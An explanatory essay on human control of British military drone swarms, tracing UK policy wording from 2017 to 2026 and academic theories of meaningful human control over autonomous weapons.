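# Human control of military drone swarms: human-machine teaming, fewer operators and the British pledge

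## What a drone swarm is and what Britain promised in 2019

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft, that share information and coordinate with each other towards a common goal. Armed forces want swarms largely because a few people might be able to operate many machines, whereas today each machine needs its own crew. It is less clear how much those people would still control, especially if the machines were armed. The British government took a position on this on 28 March 2019, in a press release about a research contract.

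The release, *£2.5-million injection for drone swarms*, came from the Defence and Security Accelerator, the arm of the Ministry of Defence that pays outside firms to develop new technology. The agency had awarded £2.5 million, its largest single contract at the time, to a consortium led by Blue Bear Systems Research, with Airbus, Plextek, IQHQ and the University of Durham as partners. In a project called "Many Drones Make Light Work", the consortium would spend 18 months getting a swarm of about 20 aircraft ready to fly before a military audience.

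The text includes two aims, to use fewer operators and to keep a human in control. Ian Williams-Wynn, Blue Bear's managing director, said that his company would use autonomy and machine learning "to reduce the number of operators required", along with the time needed to train them and the mental load on each during a mission. The agency shared this aim, writing that the forces were looking for robots that deliver more military capability with fewer people. It also wrote that a future phase of the project would seek a more "self-sufficient" swarm for complex and contested environments, and that human-machine teaming would stay at the core of the research to ensure that "the human remains firmly in control of the system".

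The second aim commits the government to rather little. It concerns a phase of research that had not begun, so it set no condition that a swarm would have to meet before the forces could use it. The agency named human-machine teaming as the means, but did not say who "the human" was, what control would involve or whether it extended to attack. Control might mean approving each of the swarm's actions, being able to stop it, or only launching and recalling it. Someone who can order 20 aircraft back to base has some control over the swarm but may have no say in what each aircraft does on the way.

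It may have seemed unnecessary to say so, because the uses on its list are mostly mild: situational awareness, medical assistance, resupply, finding and disposing of explosives, and "confusion and deception". Only the last is plainly a combat task. The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Competition document* (2018), which set the terms on which firms bid for the contract, had also ruled out weapons on the aircraft. But an unarmed swarm can still have a part in an attack. In one of the missions in the document, the swarm searches a large area, detects an object of interest, and changes its behaviour to identify and track the object. It then either passes the object to another system outside the swarm or acts against it without explosives, for example by jamming. The agency did not specify what the other system would do with the object, so that system could be a gun or a missile.

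The release ends with a different kind of swarm. A new £160 million fund would pay for "swarm squadrons" of networked drones to confuse and overwhelm enemy air defences, working with F-35 and Typhoon jets so that their pilots could deliver "lethal combat power" more safely. Gavin Williamson, then defence secretary, had promised these squadrons the month before, in a speech summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Gavin Williamson sets out vision for defence in Global Britain* (2019). BBC News' *Gavin Williamson* gave an expected cost of £7 million and reported that the drones could be in operation by the end of 2019. The words about firm control come earlier in the release and refer to "this research", meaning the Blue Bear project, so strictly they do not cover the squadrons.

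### The terms of the pledge

An operator is the person who directs or supervises drones during a mission, as distinct from the commander who orders it. In 2018 the agency estimated that each remotely piloted aircraft then in service needed at least one operator and typically two or more, because somebody has to fly it or closely manage its flight and somebody has to work the sensors. In the first round of the competition, the Centre for Defence Enterprise, predecessor of the Defence and Security Accelerator, had sought ways for a single operator to command more than 20 drones (*Competition document*, 2016). Two years and two rounds of research later, the accelerator described a larger team, with one operator for the aircraft and one or two more for the sensors and the information coming back. Even a team of three would be a large saving, since 20 aircraft with two operators each need 40 people,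 about 13 times as many.

Human-machine teaming, which was meant to keep the human in control, divides a task between people and machines so that each does the part it does better and the two can adjust to each other. The fullest British account at the time was the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note meant to guide the design of future forces. Its example is a 2005 chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters with strong machines, because they were better at steering their computers towards the positions worth examining. In war, the ministry expected machines to take over sorting, searching and counting, while people kept the judgements that depend on context. For example, a soldier storming a building may have to decide whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who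 has picked one up. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a January 2024 policy guide from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, still treats combining human judgement with technology as central to deterring or winning a great-power war.

In both documents, the purpose of teaming is to beat an opponent. That does not ensure human control, since a team may well perform better because its human members do less. The ministry saw some of this danger, and warned in the 2018 note that software might filter information until only one decision looked rational to the operator, which would produce "the illusion of a human made decision". It also warned against automating whatever can be automated and leaving people the remainder, which tends to produce systems that are cheap but fragile. The 2019 release's reference to human-machine teaming therefore does not settle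 what the operator would control, because the term covers arrangements in which the operator decides a great deal and others in which the operator decides almost nothing.

A more exact vocabulary for weapons describes the operator's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target, decides to attack it and attacks. An operator in the loop must approve each attack before it happens. An operator on the loop watches and can veto an attack that the machine would otherwise carry out. When people are out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after the weapon is launched. An autonomous weapon is one that, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may still have an operator on the loop, because it needs no human action to attack unless the operator chooses to veto. The 2019 pledge is clearly compatible with the first two arrangements.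 On a generous reading, it also allows the third, if whoever launches the swarm counts as its controller.

British officials used "autonomous" in a narrower way at the time. The 2018 note defines an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action without depending on human oversight. A drone that matches a camera image to a stored picture of a tank and dives on it would be an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, but arguably not in the British one, because it doesn't understand anyone's intent. The note repeats the ministry's standing assurance that it neither had nor planned lethal autonomous weapons, but under this definition the assurance excluded less than a casual reader would suppose. In the same passage, the ministry accepted that Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, was "very highly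 automated". *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, welcomes signs of flexibility in the note and credits them to pressure from civil society and parliament.

### Swarms and single operator, multi-platform control

A drone swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that reacts collectively to situations nobody planned for. Much of what is called swarming is simpler. Robert Tollast, a research fellow at RUSI, makes this distinction in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 RUSI commentary. He argues that present technology is best described as single operator, multi-platform control, in which one person directs several drones that need not coordinate with one another. An operator with a mission-planning app can launch tens of long-range drones in one salvo, and each then flies its own route.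 The drones in Chinese light shows, which some commentators take as a preview of an invasion of Taiwan, only follow a program written in advance.

The difference lies partly in where the computing happens. In experiments at MIT in 2006, already called swarms, a computer on the ground fed data to a handful of drones, and each flight took weeks to plan. Small aircraft could not carry enough processing power to do their own computing until about 2015, when suitable chips came on the market. They also have to communicate by radio without interfering with each other, and this difficulty was long a reason to dismiss the idea. The British competition required a swarm in the strict sense, in which the aircraft formed their own network and divided up the work again in real time when one of them failed or was shot down.

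Such swarms remain rare on the battlefield. RUSI's commentary says nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine, where one specialist described the combat swarm to Tollast as "the holy grail". The closest example was Operation Spiderweb in 2025, when Ukraine sent 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian strategic bombers, an attack Tollast calls only "swarm-like". The line between a swarm and a salvo under one operator is also blurred. Tollast thinks it would be technically easy to let such a salvo re-route itself or turn back when it meets jamming. At one point he also describes swarms as whatever hardware and software lets one operator control many vehicles, though elsewhere he distinguishes swarms from that kind of control.

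This loose usage obscures a distinction that matters for human control. When one operator directs many separate drones, each drone acts on an order that a person gave it, and the operator's attention limits how many drones they can direct. A swarm eases that limit because the operator can give the group a goal and let the aircraft divide the tasks among themselves. But the operator may not know beforehand which aircraft will go where or, if they are armed, which will attack what. Under the ministry's own definition, an autonomous system's overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be. In the kind of swarm that saves the most operators, a person's "control of the system" is therefore the weakest evidence that they control each aircraft.

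### Why armed forces want fewer operators

Trained drone operators are scarce. Tollast puts the British Army's tactical drone operators at several hundred, probably less than half a percent of the force, and Ukraine, after years of full-scale war, trained only 5,000 last year. Recruitment has improved, but it will not soon provide a pilot for every drone the army means to buy. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the government says it inherited an army in a recruitment crisis and reports that the army took in 980 more people than it lost in the year to the end of March 2026. As Tollast points out, each operator also relies on drivers, engineers, signallers, electronic-warfare specialists and the people who assemble the bombs. Most of that work remains when one operator flies ten drones instead of one, so a cut in operators can overstate the saving in people.

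In its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence expected robots to let an army increase its mass, the quantity of force it can bring to bear, without adding people. Cheap machines can take losses that no commander would accept among soldiers, and they can swamp defences built to stop a few expensive aircraft. The note includes an American general's story of an ally who fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 quadcopter. The side with the quadcopters keeps this advantage only while it has people to fly them, so military plans tend to combine greater mass with fewer operators. The 2026 plan includes over £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years, and swarms are among the four priorities of a new £100 million taskforce on artificial intelligence.

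Reducing danger is another reason to want fewer operators. Dstl's *Robotics and autonomous systems*, from the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reserves robots for work that is "dull, dirty, dangerous", or otherwise hard on body or mind. Drones already take the pilot out of the aircraft, but the pilot may still be close to the enemy. Video links for small drones can fail after a few kilometres, and most drone engagements in Ukraine take place well within ten kilometres, so using fewer operators often means fewer people within reach of enemy fire.

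None of this shows that the saving is achievable. The ministry itself called it simplistic to assume that automation will "effortlessly increase spans of command", meaning the number of subordinates or machines that one person can direct. Automated systems tend to work well until they meet a situation their designers did not foresee, and then a person who has stopped paying attention has to take over. An operator with 20 drones can expect this to happen more often than an operator with one, and will have less time to deal with each problem.

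The 2019 project did not have to face the hardest version of this problem, because its swarm was to carry no weapons. It ended with a flight trial of 20 drones, announced in Dstl's *Swarming drones concept flies closer to reality*, which tested whether such a swarm was feasible and useful. The UK Ministry of Defence has since set aside £220 million for armed autonomous drones to fly alongside Apache attack helicopters. The 2019 assurance did not address whether one person, or a few, can have real control over many armed drones. It needs an answer to that question if operators are to become fewer as the drones become more numerous and better armed.

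## How British policy on the human role has changed

Britain sets out its policy on who controls its weapons in texts other than the 2019 press release, which was a minor statement about one research project. The Ministry of Defence has changed the policy's wording several times. In 2017 it promised human control of every weapon. Since 2022 it has promised human involvement that suits the context, a looser standard, although in 2024 it added that this must amount to "meaningful human control". During 2026 ministers and officials began to speak more openly about taking people out of the decision than the ministry had in any of these texts.

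### From control to involvement

The 2017 promise appears in the ministry's doctrine on unmanned aircraft, Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2. Doctrine is guidance for the armed forces and has no legal force, but this passage set out government policy. It stated that people would always control the operation of British weapons, to guarantee oversight, authority and accountability. It also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

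This commitment covers all weapons at all times, which makes it, on its face, the strongest Britain has made. But the ministry left "control" undefined, so it could treat whoever fired a missile as the person in control, even if the missile picked out its own target after launch. It also used "autonomous" in the same narrow sense as in its 2018 note on human-machine teaming. Nobody had a weapon that was autonomous in that sense, so Britain gave up no existing weapon by making the pledge.

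In June 2022 the ministry published a policy statement on artificial intelligence called "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible". It did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, since an engineer who tests a drone's software is involved in its later attacks but does not control them. The term "context-appropriate" weakens the commitment further, because someone has to judge in each case how much involvement is appropriate.

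The ministry was also more candid in the 2022 policy than in the doctrine. It now accepted that British forces might use a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, which most people would call autonomous, subject to a condition. To meet the condition, a person could supervise the weapon in real time, or people could set limits on its operation beforehand. The ministry argued that real-time supervision would sometimes be a needless constraint, for example on a warship that has to shoot at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

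Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones over an area for an hour with orders to attack any tank they find, and nobody approves the individual attacks. People are then out of the loop from launch. The 2022 policy may still permit the mission, because the commander chose the place, time and kind of target. The mission would be easier to justify over open desert than over a town, but the policy has no rule that settles either case in advance. An officer who wanted to know whether the mission was allowed would have to ask someone in the ministry.

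Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, has used a stronger phrase, "overarching meaningful control", though the laboratory does not set the rules for commanders. The phrase brings back the word "control", and "meaningful" presumably excludes an operator who presses a button without knowing what it will do. "Overarching" is less reassuring, since it suggests control of the mission as a whole and perhaps not of each attack.

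### The House of Lords asks for a definition

A House of Lords committee examined the 2022 wording in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. The committee accepted that context-appropriate control is hard to define. Such control depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well the operator is trained, and where, when and for how long the weapon is used. But the committee thought the lack of a definition of autonomous weapons made it hard for Britain to form a policy on them or take a full part in international talks. It proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify and choose targets and use lethal force against them without further action by the operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some freedom of decision in those functions.

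The government declined, and the Ministry of Defence gave two main reasons in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). First, opponents of autonomous weapons tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which the ministry considered a threat to British defence with Russia at war in Ukraine. Second, the committee's definition is based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls its users apply, so a ban might cover a weapon that its operators never allow to act alone.

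The second reason is partly persuasive. In many modern weapons, a software setting may be all that separates advising an operator from attacking unaided, and a ban on weapons with the potential to attack unaided would cover both uses. But this is an argument about what a ban should cover, and a government can define a category without banning it. The ministry had in effect already done so in 2022, when it referred to weapons which "identify, select and attack targets", a phrase very close to the committee's description of full autonomy. It therefore had a rule for these weapons while refusing to call them autonomous.

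The reply was firmer on control than the 2022 policy, though not consistently. The Ministry of Defence wrote that "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement, must always be considered", which leaves room to consider it and decide against it. Elsewhere the ministry described a commitment to "ensuring" meaningful human control, and in a passage on training it wanted control and accountability "maintained at all times". These stronger versions partly return to the 2017 promise. They also treat human involvement as a means of achieving control, so a critic could in principle object that a particular kind of involvement does not achieve it.

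The ministry explained that context includes the weapon's purpose, the physical and digital environment, the likely threats, the risks in the system's behaviour and the applicable regulations. It said an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. These examples are sensible because there are few civilians on the open sea, and a missile defence may be useless if it has to wait for permission.

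The definition of human involvement is broader, covering every point in a system's life at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what the system does. Before a weapon is used, they write policy, manage risks, test the system and train its operators. While it is in use, they choose targets, set its parameters and monitor its performance. Afterwards, they investigate what happened and update the system. Britain had already presented this lifecycle approach to the UN in working papers in 2018 and 2020.

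There is good reason to look at the whole lifecycle. Whether a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank depends heavily on the data its developers used and the tests it passed, and an operator watching a small screen may have little chance of catching the error. But the approach also lets the ministry count work done years earlier, by people who will never see the target, towards human involvement in an attack. The reply sets no minimum for human involvement during the mission and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise, so the forces could cut the operators of an armed swarm from ten to one and still comply with it.

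The ministry conceded more to the committee on training. The committee wanted operators to know enough about a system's workings and limits to have the "confidence and capacity" to override it, and the ministry agreed, adding only that they did not need an engineer's knowledge. The ministry was considering a separate trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular recertification. If the forces adopt this, a swarm may have fewer operators, but they may also be harder to recruit and replace, and part of the saving would go on training them.

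The Ministry of Defence was less specific about legal reviews. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The committee asked what would trigger a new review of a weapon that keeps learning after deployment. The ministry replied that a new review would be appropriate if an update produced "material changes" in the weapon. It conceded that learning systems may require changes to the review process, but did not say how much a system could change before it needed another review.

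In the same reply, the ministry repeated a commitment to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons "at all times", however it uses AI in the systems around them. It did not qualify this commitment by referring to context, but it chose looser wording for other weapons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a nuclear launch is a single, very rare decision, whereas a swarm might require dozens of smaller ones in an afternoon.

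### What ministers said and funded in 2026

In February 2026 the government began a review of its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous military systems. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, went further in a May interview after a drone industry summit in Riga. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes him as saying that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

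If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that a person approves each attack, the two halves of this statement conflict, because a requirement that lapses "when required" is only a default. Carns nevertheless insisted that his view was consistent with existing policy, and he was right about the 2022 text. When the ministry accepted that people could exercise control by setting limits beforehand, it gave up the principle that humans should always choose the targets, if it ever held it. The newspaper still described ministers as re-examining that principle. Carns also pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

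His conclusion was less new than his reason for it, the enemy's lack of scruples. The ministry's examples in 2024 were situations where a person is too slow or few civilians are present. An enemy's lack of scruples is a different kind of reason because it applies equally in a city and at sea. It could perhaps come under "the nature of possible threats", one of the ministry's contextual factors. But if an enemy's conduct is enough reason to remove the operator, context is no longer much of a restraint in the wars Britain is preparing for.

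The Financial Times reported that some officials wanted to go further than Carns and make human involvement optional. This would contradict the 2022 policy, which says it "must" be present. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly forbids removing people from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

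An accident earlier that month showed what could go wrong. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones, apparently meant for a Russian oil facility, struck an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the newspaper of an unconfirmed theory in the Latvian military that the drones, possibly affected by jamming, had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If it is correct, the people who launched the drones had chosen a lawful type of target and a place, but the drones still hit a country allied with Ukraine's supporters.

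In June the government created Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery). In a letter on AI that month, the government named swarms as one of the taskforce's four priorities. The UK Ministry of Defence lists the others as automated planning, intelligence processing, and operations where the enemy disrupts signals. The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, works in sprints of six to nine months, and has special "permissions and operating freedoms" so that it can deliver as fast as developers work. The ministry did not specify those freedoms. Short sprints leave less time for the testing and review that the ministry says make up much of human involvement.

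The Defence Investment Plan followed on 30 June. Project NYX should deliver up to 24 armed drones by 2030 to fly with Apache helicopters. The UK Ministry of Defence calls these drones armed and autonomous, and also plans to buy weapons for them. The plan also includes £50 million for equipment that aircraft can release in flight, "such as swarms of small drones", and £300 million to begin a programme of autonomous jets to accompany fighters. These are statements of intent, not binding contracts, and the ministry may change the scope of any of the programmes or cancel them.

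The plan does not cover who would approve an attack by these drones, how many one operator would supervise, or what human involvement the ministry considers appropriate. An investment plan is mainly about money, so the omission does not amount to a change of policy. In the same document, the ministry promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI and "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and its responsible use. It called the frameworks critical to keeping the public's trust, but gave no date for either the approach or the frameworks. It also put its new Uncrewed Systems Centre in charge of finding a regulatory pathway for autonomous systems, so work on the rules was proceeding at the same time as the orders for the drones.

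Dan Jarvis signed the plan as defence secretary after John Healey resigned. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that by 1 September Wes Streeting had replaced Jarvis, and Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Streeting, Britain's third defence secretary that summer, thus became responsible for commitments he had not signed.

### The Digital Targeting Web

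The UK Ministry of Defence is building the Digital Targeting Web, a network through which a swarm that finds a target can pass on the information. It will connect "sensors", such as a drone's camera, to "deciders", who choose how to respond, and to "effectors", such as a gun, a missile or a jammer. Any sensor could in principle supply information to any weapon. Parliament's research office, POST, says the web will be a series of connected systems rather than a single one, with the first parts due in 2026. The ministry has allotted it £1.8 billion over four years.

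The web's main purpose is speed. POST compares it with Ukraine's DELTA, a network that, according to the Ukrainian government, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that 26 companies won contracts to develop software for "Decide", the middle step of the British Army's targeting cycle. The software is meant to support decisions, and the contracts do not show that it would replace the person who makes them.

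The ministry's slides on the web caused more concern. In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, published slides that included the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". This reverses the priority in the 2022 policy, which requires human involvement and lets the context determine its form. Under the new phrase, the machine acts unless there is a reason to involve a person, and somebody has to decide what counts as a reason.

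How alarming this is depends on which tasks the machine would do. Most tasks in a targeting web are routine, such as moving images, matching reports of the same vehicle and finding out which guns are in range, and an officer does not need to approve each one. If the slogan applies only to these tasks, a person could still approve every attack. If it also applies to choosing targets, the operator could at best veto the software's choice, and only when the software raises an alert. The slogan could mean either, and it comes from a slide, which is not policy.

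The UK Government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), from the same programme, suggests similar priorities in more careful language. One of its guiding criteria for industry is "Assume automation; prove trust". Developers should design for operations at machine speed, with rules written into the software, explainable decisions, and audit trails that nobody can alter. After a wrongful strike, investigators could use these audit trails to reconstruct who or what chose the target. This would help to establish accountability, but it would not give an operator more time before the strike.

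The programme may also move more slowly than its slogans suggest. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November, Noah Sylvia calls the web a strong concept whose success depends on aligning organisations, technology and trust across the forces. If commanders do not trust the network, it will either go unused or have people checking its every output, and the time it was supposed to save will be lost.

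The Bureau also reported that the ministry's AI ethics panel had stopped meeting. The panel, which the ministry set up in 2021, was chaired by a senior official and had members from universities, industry, civil society and defence. It helped write the ethical principles behind the 2022 policy. By February 2024 it had met six times, most recently in September 2023. The Lords committee wanted the panel to examine autonomous weapons and the use of AI in actual conflicts, and the Ministry of Defence replied that the panel's remit already covered both. The ministry promised to publish the minutes and was considering whether independent experts could examine sensitive cases. The panel was advisory and could not stop a weapon, but without it outsiders have one fewer place to ask what "context-appropriate" means for a particular system.

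### Britain's position on a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block a result. The Lords committee wanted Britain to lead efforts toward a swift agreement prohibiting weapons incompatible with the laws of war. The government replied that those laws already prohibit such weapons and apply to any technology. For example, they forbid using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether or not a computer aims it.

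Britain has taken part in the talks. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles against autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with the laws of war, with measures to ensure accountability for other autonomous weapons. In May it joined 51 other states in a statement supporting an "appropriate level" of human involvement. Later that year it agreed to a new mandate for negotiators to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The Ministry of Defence has been willing to write down how existing law applies and what counts as good practice, but it has resisted a new prohibition that goes beyond existing law. By September 2026 the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) was describing the talks on a binding instrument as having "so far stalled".

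In a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted by the Financial Times, the British government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons, would not develop them, and thought that no state should. It defined these as weapons operating "without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". This makes the assurance close to circular, because a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets does not count as fully autonomous if the ministry judges the human involvement appropriate and names someone who is responsible. Britain could therefore acquire a swarm of such drones and still truthfully give the same assurance.

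This also changes the scope of the assurance, which in 2017 excluded a machine that did not exist and in 2024 excluded weapons that the ministry itself considers badly supervised. No government would admit to owning such weapons.

### The case for flexible wording and the case against

The best argument for the British wording is that no single rule fits every weapon. If a person had to approve each attack, the navy would have to switch off the automatic mode of anti-missile guns such as Phalanx, and sailors would die without any civilians being protected. A rule loose enough to allow Phalanx would be far too loose for a swarm hunting individuals in a town. A standard that varies with the context avoids both problems. It also lasts longer than a rule written for one year's equipment.

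The popular argument from adversaries, that a force needing a person for every shot might lose to one that doesn't, would be a reason to permit more autonomy, but it does not explain why the British standard has to be vague. The Financial Times mentions Russia's Lancet drones, which may select targets with little human involvement, and a British officer's warning in a lecture that machines "are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". Ukraine also has such a drone, the Saker Scout, which uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of equipment, as well as infantry. The Ministry of Defence could permit more autonomy in precise terms, for example by publishing that drones may attack armoured vehicles without individual approval in areas that civilians have left. The ministry also holds that the requirement of lawful and ethical effect is "immutable", so even by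 its own account there are things that an adversary's conduct cannot justify.

Secrecy would be a better defence of the vagueness, because an enemy who knew exactly when British drones need approval could exploit the delay or park tanks wherever the drones had to wait. That is a reason to keep some details from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee that hears evidence in private. The ministry says it is willing to brief Parliament this way.

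The objection to the wording is that nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the forces are following it. The 2024 reply does exclude some things, such as a weapon for which no person is accountable, or one that the forces field without training its operators. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, therefore goes too far in calling the phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness". But its criticism holds for the question that matters most with a swarm, which is how much a person must do between launch and attack. If 20 drones struck a convoy and the operator had approved nothing, the ministry could answer that the limits set beforehand were appropriate to the context, and a critic would have no published standard by which to dispute this.

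Flexible standards can work when an independent body applies them. For example, the law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and courts decide afterwards whether a driver did. Over time, their decisions let drivers know in advance what counts as reasonable. No independent body applies the British standard for weapons. The ministry chooses the level of human involvement, judges whether it was appropriate and decides how much to publish. Its internal directive on AI, JSP 936, turns the principles into procedures, but the ministry also enforces those.

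The ministry could keep the wording if it attached specific commitments to it. For each armed system, it could state what the operator approves, what the operator can only veto, how many drones one person supervises and which limits apply after launch. It could give the sensitive parts to Parliament in confidence. Project NYX would be a reasonable place to start, since 24 drones are few enough to describe and the ministry has time to do so before any are due.

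## What makes human control meaningful

By 2024 the Ministry of Defence had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", but it gave no test for whether control was meaningful. The phrase came from one of the ministry's critics, the campaign group Article 36. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box*, the group put the idea at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons with a series of papers that began in 2013.

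An early paper, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), criticised a British promise. Lord Astor, a defence minister, had just told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in 2011 the ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that looks for targets and reports them to one that fires on them unaided, and it thought this would be legal if the software properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some limits on a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so the promise would not rule out any weapon if those limits counted as control. The group wanted control over each individual attack, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the mission's aim and the weapon's likely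 effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave diplomats in Geneva an example that many writers have since repeated. An operator presses a fire button every time a light comes on, and has no other information. This operator is in the loop in the strictest sense, because no attack happens unless the button is pressed. But if an engineer wired the light directly to the gun, the gun would hit the same targets without the operator.

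The example separates the operator's position from the operator's control, which the vocabulary of the loop conflates. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop that vocabulary, partly because it sets no minimum quality for the human contribution. DiNapoli adds that the boundaries of a loop are arbitrary. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli also cites an argument that the same imaginary drone swarm could count as in, on or out of the loop, depending on where one draws the loop.

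Article 36 (2016) gave a fuller list of the group's requirements for control. It called for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users, and for accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. People had to make their judgements in time and be able to intervene if the weapon operated for long. The people who build and maintain the weapon had to be accountable, as well as the commander who uses it.

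### Tracking and tracing

A list of this kind is useful to a diplomat, but it doesn't explain why these elements matter or how to judge a weapon that has only some of them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), tried to supply the missing theory by drawing on the debate about free will. In that debate, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that for a person to be responsible for an action, the process behind it must respond to good reasons for acting otherwise and must be the person's own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors while somebody lies injured in the street fails the first condition, because he sees a good reason to go out but cannot act on it. A brainwashed man does respond to reasons, but he fails the second condition because the reasons are somebody else's.

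Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and the people around it as a single process through which people act. They derive two conditions, tracking and tracing, one from each half of the older theory, and consider both necessary.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if things were different. If a commander wants to spare children, for example, the system would have to detect correctly whether there were any at the target. If the commander then changed the plan for a good reason, the system's behaviour would have to change too. The system need not be infallible, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the task.

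A record of correct results does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new photographs. It relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Weapons can have the same flaw. Article 36 discussed shells that search a small area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and noted that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match. Such a weapon would still perform perfectly in a test area that contained only tanks.

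Limits on a weapon don't amount to tracking by themselves either. The Israeli Harpy munition flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into the radar. Its designers limited how long and how far it can fly. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence submitted to the Lords committee in 2023, Christian Enemark objects that the Harpy apparently would not break off its attack if people unexpectedly came close to the radar. Their arrival would be a strong reason to stop, but the munition has no way of responding to it.

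Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of a crash but is responsible for it because they chose to drink knowing they would drive home. With a weapon, responsibility may trace back from the operator to a commander, an engineer or an official.

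Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited their weapon is but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, overrates the weapon. Although nobody meant any harm, tracing fails because no one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

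Under this theory, the reasons a weapon tracks can be those of a commander, a legislator or a designer, not only the operator's, so someone far removed from an attack can still have control over it. Control can also be meaningful and still serve a bad end. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control. The attack is a crime for which the commander is clearly responsible.

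Tracking and tracing are too abstract for engineers to apply directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns them into four properties that a design team could work towards. Its examples are self-driving cars and hiring software, so applying the properties to armed drones takes some extrapolation.

- The system has an explicit domain of use, which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can. A swarm may be technically able to search a hospital car park and still have no business there.
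- People and machines have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities. This would fail if an operator believed that a drone was waiting for approval while the drone's software treated silence as consent.
- People have the ability and the authority to do what others hold them responsible for. Responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability.
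- Explicit links connect what the machine does to what people decided. Those people know at the time that their decision carries moral weight, and afterwards an investigator can readily find the decisions that led to an outcome.

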